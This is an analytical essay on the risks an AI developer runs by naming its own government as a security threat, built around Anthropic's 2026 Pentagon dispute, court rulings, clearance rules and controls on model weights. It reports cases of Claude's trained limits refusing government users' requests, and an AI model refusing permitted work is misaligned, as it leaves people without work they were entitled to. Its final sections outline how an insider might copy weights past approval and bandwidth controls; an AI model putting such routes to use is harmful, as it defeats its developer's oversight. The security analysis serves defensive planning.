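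Investors bought Anthropic's shares while the narrower designation was still in effect. On November 18 the company sold shares at $83 each, a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Anthropic itself was selling about 956 million shares (Anthropic, 2026), which comes to $79 billion. It already had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

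A company with that much money could survive losing several billion dollars of sales, but the loss would not be trivial. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It has also signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, about half of which is due by the end of 2030. Those commitments only make sense if sales keep growing fast, so a scare that slowed new business could hurt more than the loss of existing contracts.

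### What a clearance is worth

A facility clearance brings in no revenue by itself. To get one, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it. Its senior managers also have to qualify for their own clearances, and officials look into any foreign ownership or influence.

Losing the clearance would stop classified contracts and subcontracts. Ordinary commercial sales would continue, and so, in principle, would unclassified government work, which depends on separate approvals. Anthropic got its approval for sensitive but unclassified federal and military cloud systems in June 2025. Losing the clearance would also make it harder for a company to receive classified warnings about foreign hackers, which might matter more to the safety of its model weights than the lost income.

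The time needed to regain a clearance gives a rough idea of its value. Vetting took 18 months in Anthropic's case. If a company earned $100 million a year from classified work and had to repeat that process, it would lose about $150 million in revenue, plus any contracts that rivals took over in the meantime. That would be a serious loss for a defense start-up, but it is less than Alphabet's sales in one day.

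The vetting agency gave Anthropic its Top Secret clearance while the company's limits on military use were in force. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated those limits as a sign of a security risk before February 2026. But those limits are business terms, and the agency might be more wary of an applicant whose published security plan listed US intelligence among the possible thieves.

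The three measures that Anthropic challenged in California were the president's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's boycott and the designation. None of them withdrew its security clearance. A withdrawal would have affected only Anthropic's own classified work, whereas these measures affected its customers. Still, a company might find the loss of a clearance harder to fight, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to one, and judges have been reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions since.

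### When naming costs more than it brings in

Some risk of retaliation exists whether or not a company names its government. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts in a dispute over terms of use, without having named anyone. The relevant figure is therefore the added chance of retaliation, written Δp, that comes from the naming itself. Naming is a losing choice when

Δp × L × (1 − r) > B

with L, r and B standing, as before, for the loss, the share of it restored in time and the gain from naming. For lost sales, r may be close to zero even if the company wins its case. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had no way to recover such losses from the government afterwards. An injunction can prevent further losses, but not refund earlier ones.

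These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured Δp (the added chance of retaliation) or B (the benefit of naming the government). Suppose Anthropic would win or keep customers worth 0.1% of its revenue, about $80 million a year, by naming its government as a security threat. In a low estimate, the government only cancels a $200 million contract, the courts restore half of the loss, and naming adds one percentage point to the chance of retaliation. The expected cost is $1 million, far less than the gain. In a high estimate, the loss is $5 billion, the courts restore none of it, and naming adds 20 points. The expected cost is then $1 billion, more than twelve times the gain.

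The high cost is a thousand times the low one because the size of the loss accounts for a factor of 25, the added chance for 20 and the courts for 2. If the courts restore nothing and B stays at $80 million, the added chance at which naming the government stops being worthwhile depends on the loss as follows.

| Loss if the government retaliates | Naming stops paying when the added chance exceeds |
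|---|---|
| $200 million (the direct contract) | 40% |
| $1 billion | 8% |
| $5 billion | 1.6% |

Few people would expect one line in a security document to raise the chance of retaliation by 40 percentage points, but a rise of two points is easy to believe. The answer therefore depends mainly on whether the government can scare away the company's other customers, and very little on the contract itself. The argument is stronger if Premise 1 covers the company's dependence on everyone the government can influence.

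The table's results depend on B, which may be very small if a company already defends against every state-level attacker. If B were $1 million, an added half-percentage-point chance of losing the $200 million contract would be enough to make naming a mistake, even if nothing else were at stake.

There is some evidence that publicly opposing the government can help a company's business. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Amodei told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the app store. The D.C. Circuit cited these remarks, along with an article in the trade publication Digiday suggesting that the forgone $200 million might prove excellent marketing. But app downloads come mostly from consumers, who bring in the smaller part of Anthropic's revenue. A technical passage about intelligence agencies would also attract much less attention than a public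 quarrel with the defense secretary.

For a specialist supplier, the same calculation clearly weighs against naming its own government. If Palantir gained 0.1% of its 2024 revenue by naming the US government, it would make about $3 million, compared with its $1.2 billion a year in US government sales. Raising the chance of losing a year of those sales by a quarter of a percentage point would be enough to make this a bad bargain.

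### The government's dependence on its suppliers

A government that needs a product has less reason to punish the company that makes it. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", although he added that the Pentagon had many other vendors. When he cut the company off, he required it to keep serving the military for up to six months, because replacing Claude would take time. According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model suited to cybersecurity work, around April. By then her injunction had suspended the president's order to stop using the company's products. The NSA is also the agency Anthropic would most obviously mean if it ever named its own government as a threat.

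The government's need for Anthropic's product did not prevent the retaliation, but may have limited it. A day after the designation, a Pentagon official who had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat was still trying to agree on a contract with it. A supplier that is hard to replace is less likely to lose the government's business, but the government has more reason to force it to cooperate. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act makes sense only against a company whose product the military wants.

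Suppliers are also easier to replace one at a time than all at once. Within three months of cutting off Anthropic, the Pentagon had signed up eight other companies for its classified networks. The trade associations that supported Anthropic warned that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk, and a wider withdrawal would be much harder for the Pentagon to manage than the loss of one vendor. If the leading developers all named the US government as a threat in the same terms, it could not exclude them all without giving up the best models. Each would then run a smaller risk than a developer that acted alone, whose competitors would be ready to take over its contracts.

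## What happened when a cleared AI supplier opposed the Pentagon in public

Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing to a test of premises 2, 3 and 4, which concern how officials read public opposition, how they respond and who repairs the damage. Anthropic, which held a Top Secret facility clearance, refused a contract term and publicly explained why. The next day, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The test is imperfect because Anthropic was objecting to misuse by a customer and never listed the US government among the attackers who might steal its model weights.

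### From a contract clause to a government-wide ban

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI portal. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that both had applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude all along.

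Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December 4 to March 4. His reasons for the two limits were partly technical. He didn't think Claude was reliable enough to attack targets on its own, and he thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He offered more than once to help the military change suppliers if it found the limits unacceptable.

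Both sides argued their case in public while these talks went on. On January 9 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* the same month and discussed the subject in a New York Times interview on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth as refusing to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

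Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei answered in a public statement on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He added that military decisions belonged to the government and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

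President Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and ordered everyone who did business with the military to boycott the company. Judge Lin wrote in her first ruling, reprinted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that under these orders the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and that a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defense contractor.

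Agencies complied at once. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, suspended Claude that day, and on February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo by Michael dated March 2. Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on March 3.

Anthropic received its notice on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here". The talks failed, but the government remained interested in Anthropic's products. On April 7 the company announced that it would offer Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work, and on April 17 Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials. According to news reports from around then, the White House budget office was preparing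 rules that would let agencies use Mythos, and NASA, like the National Security Agency, had begun deploying it.

### The government's case

The February 27 posts included insults (the president called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs"), but the Pentagon also had a serious argument that a commander who plans around a model has to know it will do the job. Anthropic writes limits into its contracts and also trains limits into Claude. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that the trained limits had stopped the model more than once from doing what government users asked. In one incident the government cited, Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

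The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic would interfere in the middle of a war. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software. According to the D.C. Circuit, a dispute followed over whether the contract allowed that use in an operation still under way overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to their limits at a meeting in December, but expected the military to call them for approval in real time. If that is accurate, an officer would understandably want a different supplier.

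The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk whether or not it intends sabotage. The institute, which is close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It also argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same argument in a post reported by the government technology outlet MeriTalk.

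The Pentagon argued that it might not be able to avoid Claude just by not buying it, as a customer who distrusts a supplier usually can, because Claude also reaches the military inside other contractors' products. Government lawyers added that nobody can inspect an AI model well enough to find every hidden change, so accepting the next version means trusting whoever made it.

Judge Lin answered most of this. The agency in the 2025 incident was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before February 27 that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before use, and Anthropic has no access to it afterwards. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining reason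 for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

The argument about reliability is a good reason to choose another supplier for combat systems, but a poor reason to stop a defense contractor from using Claude to answer customers' emails. It is also hard to reconcile with the government's own conduct, since Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the product he then declared a danger. Trusting the company with cyber defense but not with weapons would explain the interest in Mythos, but a customer who expected sabotage would not trust it with either.

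### What the law protects

American law gives contractors some protection when the government punishes them for speaking, under a rule first developed for public employees. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for a teacher whom a school board had fired for criticizing its spending in a letter to a newspaper. Courts now weigh the speaker's interest in commenting on a matter of public concern against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. The Court extended this test to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), in which a Kansas trash hauler had lost his contract after criticizing the county commissioners. The Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

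The government can also punish a speaker by pressuring the speaker's business partners. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the NRA had a valid claim if, as it alleged, a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its views. Hegseth's boycott resembles this because he threatened other companies with the loss of military business to make them stop working with Anthropic.

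Judge Lin thought the *Pickering* test, which is more favorable to the government, did not apply. That test covers the government's choices as a customer about whom to hire, and a boycott of a company's private business goes well beyond that. She added that Anthropic would win even under that test.

The designations also raised the question of what counts as a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made them under two statutes, and AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* gives this as part of the reason the two courts disagreed as early as the spring.

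| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions with malice, or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who may use the power | The defense secretary, for national security systems | The head of an agency, for its information technology |
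| Warning to the supplier | None required in the statute | Required, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin struck the designation down on August 27 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25 |

Both laws let the Pentagon keep a supplier out of subcontracts as well as direct purchases, but neither authorizes a boycott of the supplier's private customers. Government lawyers conceded this in court. According to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they also told Judge Lin that the § 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude outside Pentagon work, or even from using it under a general license to write software for military systems. But Hegseth never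 withdrew his post, and the government refused to agree to an injunction against it.

### Two courts, two causes

Judge Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motivating factor in the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions without the speech.

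She relied heavily on officials' words. Hegseth had written of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael had complained in a memo that Anthropic had used the negotiations for public relations and was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain concern before the argument reached the newspapers, although the two usage limits were by then about two years old. The private emails were polite throughout. She inferred from the contrast between these emails and the public denunciation that officials objected more to the publicity than to the company's contracting position. She thought they might well have signed a contract with Anthropic once they had made an example of it.

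Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges concluded the opposite on September 25. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints their reasoning at length. They accepted that the First Amendment protects what Anthropic said about AI and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but found no causal link between the speech and the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract in 2025. Amodei's January essay called for safeguards on AI weapons in democracies, and the Pentagon went on negotiating. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause. The majority gave little weight to his rhetoric because his post also demanded unrestricted access "for every lawful purpose".

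The same panel had suggested as much in April, when it refused to suspend the designation and described Anthropic's refusal of contract terms as the impetus for it, The Volokh Conspiracy reported. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued in March that turning down a contract term is not itself speech, however principled the reasons given for it. It allowed an exception if the government was in effect making Anthropic create expression to order, since a language model is partly built out of expression.

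Timing can't settle which court is right, because Amodei's statement of February 26 contained both the refusal and the criticism. The ultimatum of February 24 favors the D.C. Circuit, because Hegseth made the threat conditional on the contract clause and said nothing about the press. Michael's memo partly supports each court. He listed four things that had raised the risk, with Anthropic's insistence on its terms first and the hostile publicity third.

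The breadth of the penalty supports Judge Lin's view. Anthropic's refusal of the contract clause explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude and might want it out of its contractors' military work, but not why the arts endowment had to stop using it too. The courts were also reviewing partly different acts, since the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion under § 4713 and Judge Lin considered the broader orders. Perhaps the Pentagon excluded Claude over the contract, and the president and Hegseth then widened the punishment because the company had embarrassed them. Neither court adopted this explanation, but it fits the evidence better than either cause alone.

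### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit over the meaning of "manipulate" and "deny" in § 4713. The majority took "manipulate" to mean controlling something skillfully and "deny" to mean refusing to allow something, with no implication of bad intent, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.) The majority therefore considered Anthropic's conduct and not its motives. Henderson read the same words as covering hidden subversion by "nefarious actors". At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness in the record, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

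She objects that the majority's reading is far too broad. It would treat any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable as certain to manipulate the product. Software companies enforce license terms all the time, and most would not expect this to be likened to sabotage.

Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute, so she did not decide the free-speech claim. The 2-to-1 vote therefore overstates how much the judges disagreed about why Anthropic was punished. Two found that the contract was the cause, and Henderson gave no opinion. The split also doesn't follow party lines exactly. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

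On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not acted on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse's reason is that the court has reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court decides otherwise, the majority's account is the law in the only court that can review § 4713 exclusions.

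### What this implies for naming

According to Judge Lin's findings, officials retaliated against a supplier for saying that the military might misuse its product. Saying that the government might steal the product is arguably a worse accusation, so naming the government as a security threat could draw punishment too. This supports premise 2 (that officials would read naming as hostility) and the part of premise 3 about the government's willingness to retaliate.

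Anthropic's criticism had been in the news for weeks and stood in the way of something the defense secretary wanted. A sentence in a security framework naming the government as a threat would not get weeks of coverage or block anything he wanted. Even if Judge Lin is right, the dispute shows what an angry administration will do to a critic, but not that a technical document would make it angry.

According to the D.C. Circuit's findings, the Pentagon did not punish the company for speech alone. The January essay is the most useful evidence here, because officials knew about it and kept talking with the company. But the essay was about democracies in general, and the same officials might not tolerate seeing the NSA listed next to Russian intelligence.

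The dispute does not measure Δp, the earlier formula's term for the added chance of retaliation from naming the government as a threat. Judge Lin's account suggests that Δp is above zero, at least for criticism that gets a lot of attention, but the D.C. Circuit's account is compatible with a Δp close to zero.

The government's arguments also apply unequally to a supplier that names its own government as a threat. The complaint about control over the product does not apply, because a supplier that lists the NSA as a possible thief gains no power to refuse a military request. Even under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of § 4713, a sentence in a framework neither denies anyone a function nor manipulates a product. Security measures that followed from the sentence might do so if they limited what the government could do with a model it had bought.

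The argument from distrust applies much more easily to a supplier that publicly names its own government as a security threat. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to suit its own moral views, and that its hostility was a reason to fear this. A published security plan that treats the US government as an attacker would give them stronger evidence of hostility than any newspaper interview.

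Michael's memo combined several months of friction, including a remark by one unnamed executive, into one case against the company. A company might name its government as a threat and hear nothing for years, then find the passage quoted in a similar memo during an unrelated dispute with the Pentagon. The passage could make that dispute more damaging to the company.

### The competitors and the chilling effect

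Hegseth said none of the Pentagon's other vendors had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei told his staff that day, in a memo that soon leaked, that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". The companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms got the classified work Anthropic lost and the place on GenAI.mil it had been negotiating for.

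It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's competitors came out ahead, because the value of their classified deals is unpublished and Anthropic grew quickly without such deals. They mostly gained access, such as a place in the military's daily work, and freedom from the uncertainty that Anthropic's customers faced. Some of their employees were unhappy with the deals, or at least with how Anthropic was treated. Workers at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities, but neither company filed one there.

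The best evidence of a wider chilling effect is in two briefs that Judge Lin cited. Trade associations representing government contractors told her that their members feared similar treatment without prior "findings or process". Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage experts from debating AI's dangers publicly. She accepted both as support for her conclusion that the orders would deter an ordinary company from speaking.

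These statements come from people who wanted Anthropic to win, and they describe fear without measuring its effects. Nobody has identified a particular company that withdrew a statement or softened a security framework because of the dispute, but this is weak evidence that none did, since a company that kept quiet out of fear would be unlikely to say so. Anthropic itself was apparently not deterred. It sued twice, kept its two limits and went on publishing its policies, but few suppliers have as much money to spend on lawyers.

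The D.C. Circuit's ruling may have changed what companies fear. In April, Anthropic could still say that the case affected every contractor whose views the government disliked (Metz, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Since September, the clearer danger has been in holding out over contract terms. CCIA warned contractors that the decision let the government use a law against foreign espionage to coerce its suppliers. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using all Anthropic products, which goes further than the court required. A supplier loses business through such caution even if no official threatens anyone.

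A contractor that wanted to publish criticism of the government could be somewhat reassured by the majority's view that the First Amendment "squarely protects" such advocacy. It might be less reassured by the government's lawyer in California, who would not answer yes or no when Judge Lin asked whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president.

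### How long relief took

Anthropic sued in courts in Washington and California on March 9. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the Washington proceedings, and the California court's orders cover the rest.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the orders |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | The president and Hegseth announce the bans | 0 |
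| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and Washington | 10 |
| March 26 | Judge Lin blocks the bans and the § 3252 designation for the time being | 27 |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the § 4713 designation | 40 |
| August 27 | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims | 181 |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the § 4713 designation | 210 |
| November 20 | The request for a rehearing is still pending | 266 |

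The cases moved quickly by the standards of American litigation. The D.C. Circuit expedited its case and heard arguments within six weeks of its April order. The California case had no trial because the two sides agreed that the judge could decide on the written record, as Parloff noted in a report for the legal site Lawfare. Anthropic also had a right to ask the Pentagon to reconsider, but it did not receive an answer until early June, about three months after the designation, and the exclusion stayed in place.

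Premise 4 holds for one part of the damage and mostly fails for the other. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars to the government-wide ban and the boycott, but the court stopped both in under four weeks. Some customers had already started looking for alternatives, but the worst losses never happened. The exclusion from Pentagon work has lasted more than eight months, but it cost much less for Anthropic, which has large commercial sales.

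Whether they would do so again is less certain. The government appealed the March injunction but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the two sides then paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit. After the August ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal again. The appeals court for California does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, but its judges will have that court's ruling to consider, which found no retaliation in much the same events.

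A more careful government could also have several agencies each exclude a supplier. Section 4713 gives the heads of other agencies the same power, and every challenge would go to the court that upheld the Pentagon's exclusion. These exclusions could not apply directly to the supplier's private customers, but they could remove the supplier from much federal work, and some contractors would then find it simpler to drop the product everywhere.

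Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's contract. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from any company, and her injunction does not require it to use Claude. She also observed that the Pentagon could enforce the boycott by quietly declining to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it. Anthropic won in California largely because the president and the defense secretary had announced their reasons on social media. If a supplier named its government as a threat and the government later declined to renew its contract without explanation, the supplier would have the same constitutional rights but almost no evidence to prove its case.

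## What a cleared company can wall off, and from whom

A company that is afraid to publicly name its government as a threat can still prepare for that threat in private. Cleared companies already know how to keep information in one part of the business from reaching another, but the American rules that require this exist to protect the government's secrets. They do much less to protect a company's own secrets, such as model weights, from the government.

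### How the rules divide a company

The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets the rules for every business that receives classified information from a federal agency. An employee may see a classified document only if she has a clearance, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a need-to-know. Need-to-know means that someone who already holds the document has decided she requires it for her part of a contract. A Top Secret clearance alone therefore doesn't let an engineer read another project's files. Companies must also keep clearance requests to a minimum and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff.

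Three management roles always need a clearance: the senior official in charge, the facility security officer, and the head of the program that watches for disloyal or careless insiders. The senior official must base decisions on classified threat reports. Other directors and executives can stay uncleared if the supervising agency agrees and the board formally excludes them from classified information.

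The company also has to give the government information and access. It must tell the FBI about possible espionage, sabotage or subversion at any of its sites, and tell its supervising agency about suspicious contacts and anything that casts doubt on a cleared employee. Inspectors sometimes arrive unannounced, and they may examine any area under the company's control. During an investigation the company must hand over personnel and security records and arrange private interviews with its staff.

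Foreign owners face stricter limits as their influence grows. If a foreign shareholder has too few votes for a board seat, a board resolution may be enough. A shareholder with a seat but no control may have to accept a cleared American as an outside director. One that controls the company can be represented on the board but cannot hold a majority. Under the strictest arrangements, the proxy agreement and the voting trust, the owner gives up most ownership rights to cleared American citizens whom the government has approved, according to an earlier edition (2014) of the Code of Federal Regulations.

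| Device | What it protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know and personal clearances | The government's secrets | Employees without a role in the contract |
| Exclusion of uncleared executives | The government's secrets | The company's own leaders |
| Reports on staff and suspicious contacts | Mainly the government's secrets, and sometimes the company's | Foreign spies and disloyal staff |
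| Inspections and access to records | The government's secrets | Careless or dishonest companies |
| Limits on foreign owners | The government's secrets | Foreign shareholders and governments |

None of these measures is meant to protect the company from the government, and inspections give officials access to the company. The definition of an insider threat also centers on the government's interests. It covers people who might use their access to harm US national security, and it counts harm to a company's own information only if that harm affects the duty to protect classified material. An engineer who secretly gave the NSA the weights of a commercial model might not meet the definition.

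A company could still use some of the rules to limit government oversight. The supervising agency assesses a parent company and its subsidiary separately and decides whether the parent needs a clearance. An AI developer could ask to put its classified work in a cleared subsidiary and keep its weights and most of its security staff in an uncleared parent, where inspectors and clearance officials would have much less reach. The agency might refuse, though, and the subsidiary would still need models from the parent.

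Foreign ownership would be a less practical way to keep American agencies away from the weights. A foreign owner might have reason to do so, but the rules treat that owner as a danger to be contained. In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending its review of foreign ownership and influence to suppliers with no classified work, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense Contractors Must Disclose Thy Owner*.

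### Separate models on separate networks

AI companies and the military have added technical walls to the legal ones. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. When the case reached the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody disputed that Anthropic's technical role ends once it provides the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors.

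The weights don't change after delivery. Anthropic can't patch a model already in use the way a software company patches a program, so it has to train a complete replacement. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

This arrangement mostly protects the customer from the vendor. It addresses the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and it prevents the company from seeing military plans. The risk scores might help an inspector general or a congressional committee investigate misuse that Anthropic can't see, if the scores still exist and someone is willing to hand them over.

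Having no live connection to the deployed model also gives Anthropic some protection, because an agency can't easily use the model to get into Anthropic's own systems. People are a weaker barrier than networks. OpenAI has agreed to place engineers inside the military, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that the Pentagon's data has been used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a customer. Staff who do such work deal with both the agency and the company's technical teams, so an agency looking for a recruit would probably start with them.

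### What delivery gives the government

Delivering a model for classified use puts a complete copy of its weights on government-approved machines run by cleared people. Whether officials could copy the weights depends on who operates the machines. If a company such as Amazon hosts the model, an agency can send prompts and receive answers without handling the weights. If the Pentagon hosts the model itself, its administrators could probably copy the weights, and its engineers could retrain the copy to stop it refusing requests.

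Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says partners that host its protected models must have equivalent security, including logs, approval before anyone gains access, and code review by more than one person. But the company can't see into a classified deployment, so it has to rely on the host's word there. A cleared host also depends on the government for its business and its clearance, and would struggle to refuse a quiet request from officials.

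Delivering a model gives the government more access to the model it bought, but not to the company's unreleased models, training methods or other customers' data. An agency that already has a good model has less reason to steal one, though that benefit shrinks as the company trains better models.

### Controls that work on anyone

If a company can't name its own government as a threat, its most useful defenses are ones that work regardless of who the attacker is. Anthropic described several in 2025. An employee who needs the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. An engineer recruited by Washington would face the same obstacles as one recruited by Beijing.

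Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. A model's weights are a very large file, so a thief has to send a lot of data past the company's monitors. Anthropic keeps the size of its models confidential, but a two-terabyte file, for example, would take about 23 days to leave at one megabyte per second and under six hours at 100 megabytes per second. At the slower speed, a thief's temporary permission would run out long before the copy was complete. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it hoped to tighten them until theft without detection became very difficult.

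Other controls detect theft or attempted theft. In 2024 Anthropic planned to collect its security logs in one place, monitor every access to the weights, and plant fake weights that no honest employee would have a reason to open. It also planned research tools that would let staff work with a model without accessing its weights. In its July 2026 policy Anthropic says it will record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behavior by insiders. Nobody can pressure an AI reviewer by threatening its clearance or appealing to its patriotism. But Pistillo and colleagues argue that models with access to sensitive systems can themselves act like disloyal insiders, so the reviewer needs monitoring too.

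Controls on executives matter more against a home state than a foreign one, because a foreign intelligence service would struggle to recruit a chief executive, whereas a senior official in Washington can invite one to a meeting. Anthropic commits to the logging, but it only recommends that the whole industry adopt controls on chief executives.

### An agency asks an employee for the weights

Suppose an official from a US intelligence agency privately approaches a cleared engineer at an AI company. He says the country needs the company's newest unreleased model, tells her the request is classified, and asks her to copy the weights. He has no court order or directive.

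A simple company policy could stop the attempt there. If all staff know that government requests for weights go to the legal department, the engineer can refer the official to the company's lawyers. This hardly hinders an official with a valid order, but one without an order has to drop the request or put it on record.

The government's reporting rules help her less. A cleared company must report anyone, "regardless of nationality", who seeks illegal or unauthorized access to classified information, but the weights of a commercial model usually aren't classified. It must also report contacts that suggest an intelligence service "of another country" is trying to exploit an employee, but this official works for her own country. She might have to report him if he wanted to get into a cleared site, or if the company regarded his request as possible espionage. Any of these reports would go to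 the government.

That could still work, since the FBI may not know about another agency's scheme and may investigate it honestly. Federal agencies also run hotlines where contractors' employees can report security problems without fear of reprisal. But the engineer has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and if the request really is classified, she may be afraid to repeat it to anyone. The safest person to tell inside the company would be its facility security officer, who is cleared, though an official could still argue that the officer had no need-to-know.

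An employee who agrees to help the agency must still get past the approval rule. She needs a plausible reason for access and a colleague who believes it or is also working for the agency. Anthropic excluded insiders who can request access to its weights from the threats its 2025 protections had to stop, so it didn't promise that this control would hold.

Recruiting a second person is risky for the agency. Suppose one employee in ten would agree and half of those who refused would report the approach. The agency would need to approach about 20 people to find two accomplices, and about nine would report it. If it instead chose from a small cleared team that already worked with its officials, and half of them agreed, it would need to approach only about four people, and about one would report it. It might even recruit two people without being reported. A company can make this harder by requiring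 at least one approver who has no clearance and no part in government work.

The next safeguard is the set of limits on outgoing data, which fail if the engineer can carry a storage device out of the building or if the agency has help inside the cloud company that stores the weights. Central logs may still show what she did, but they are useful only if the people who read them are independent of the agency and willing to pursue the matter.

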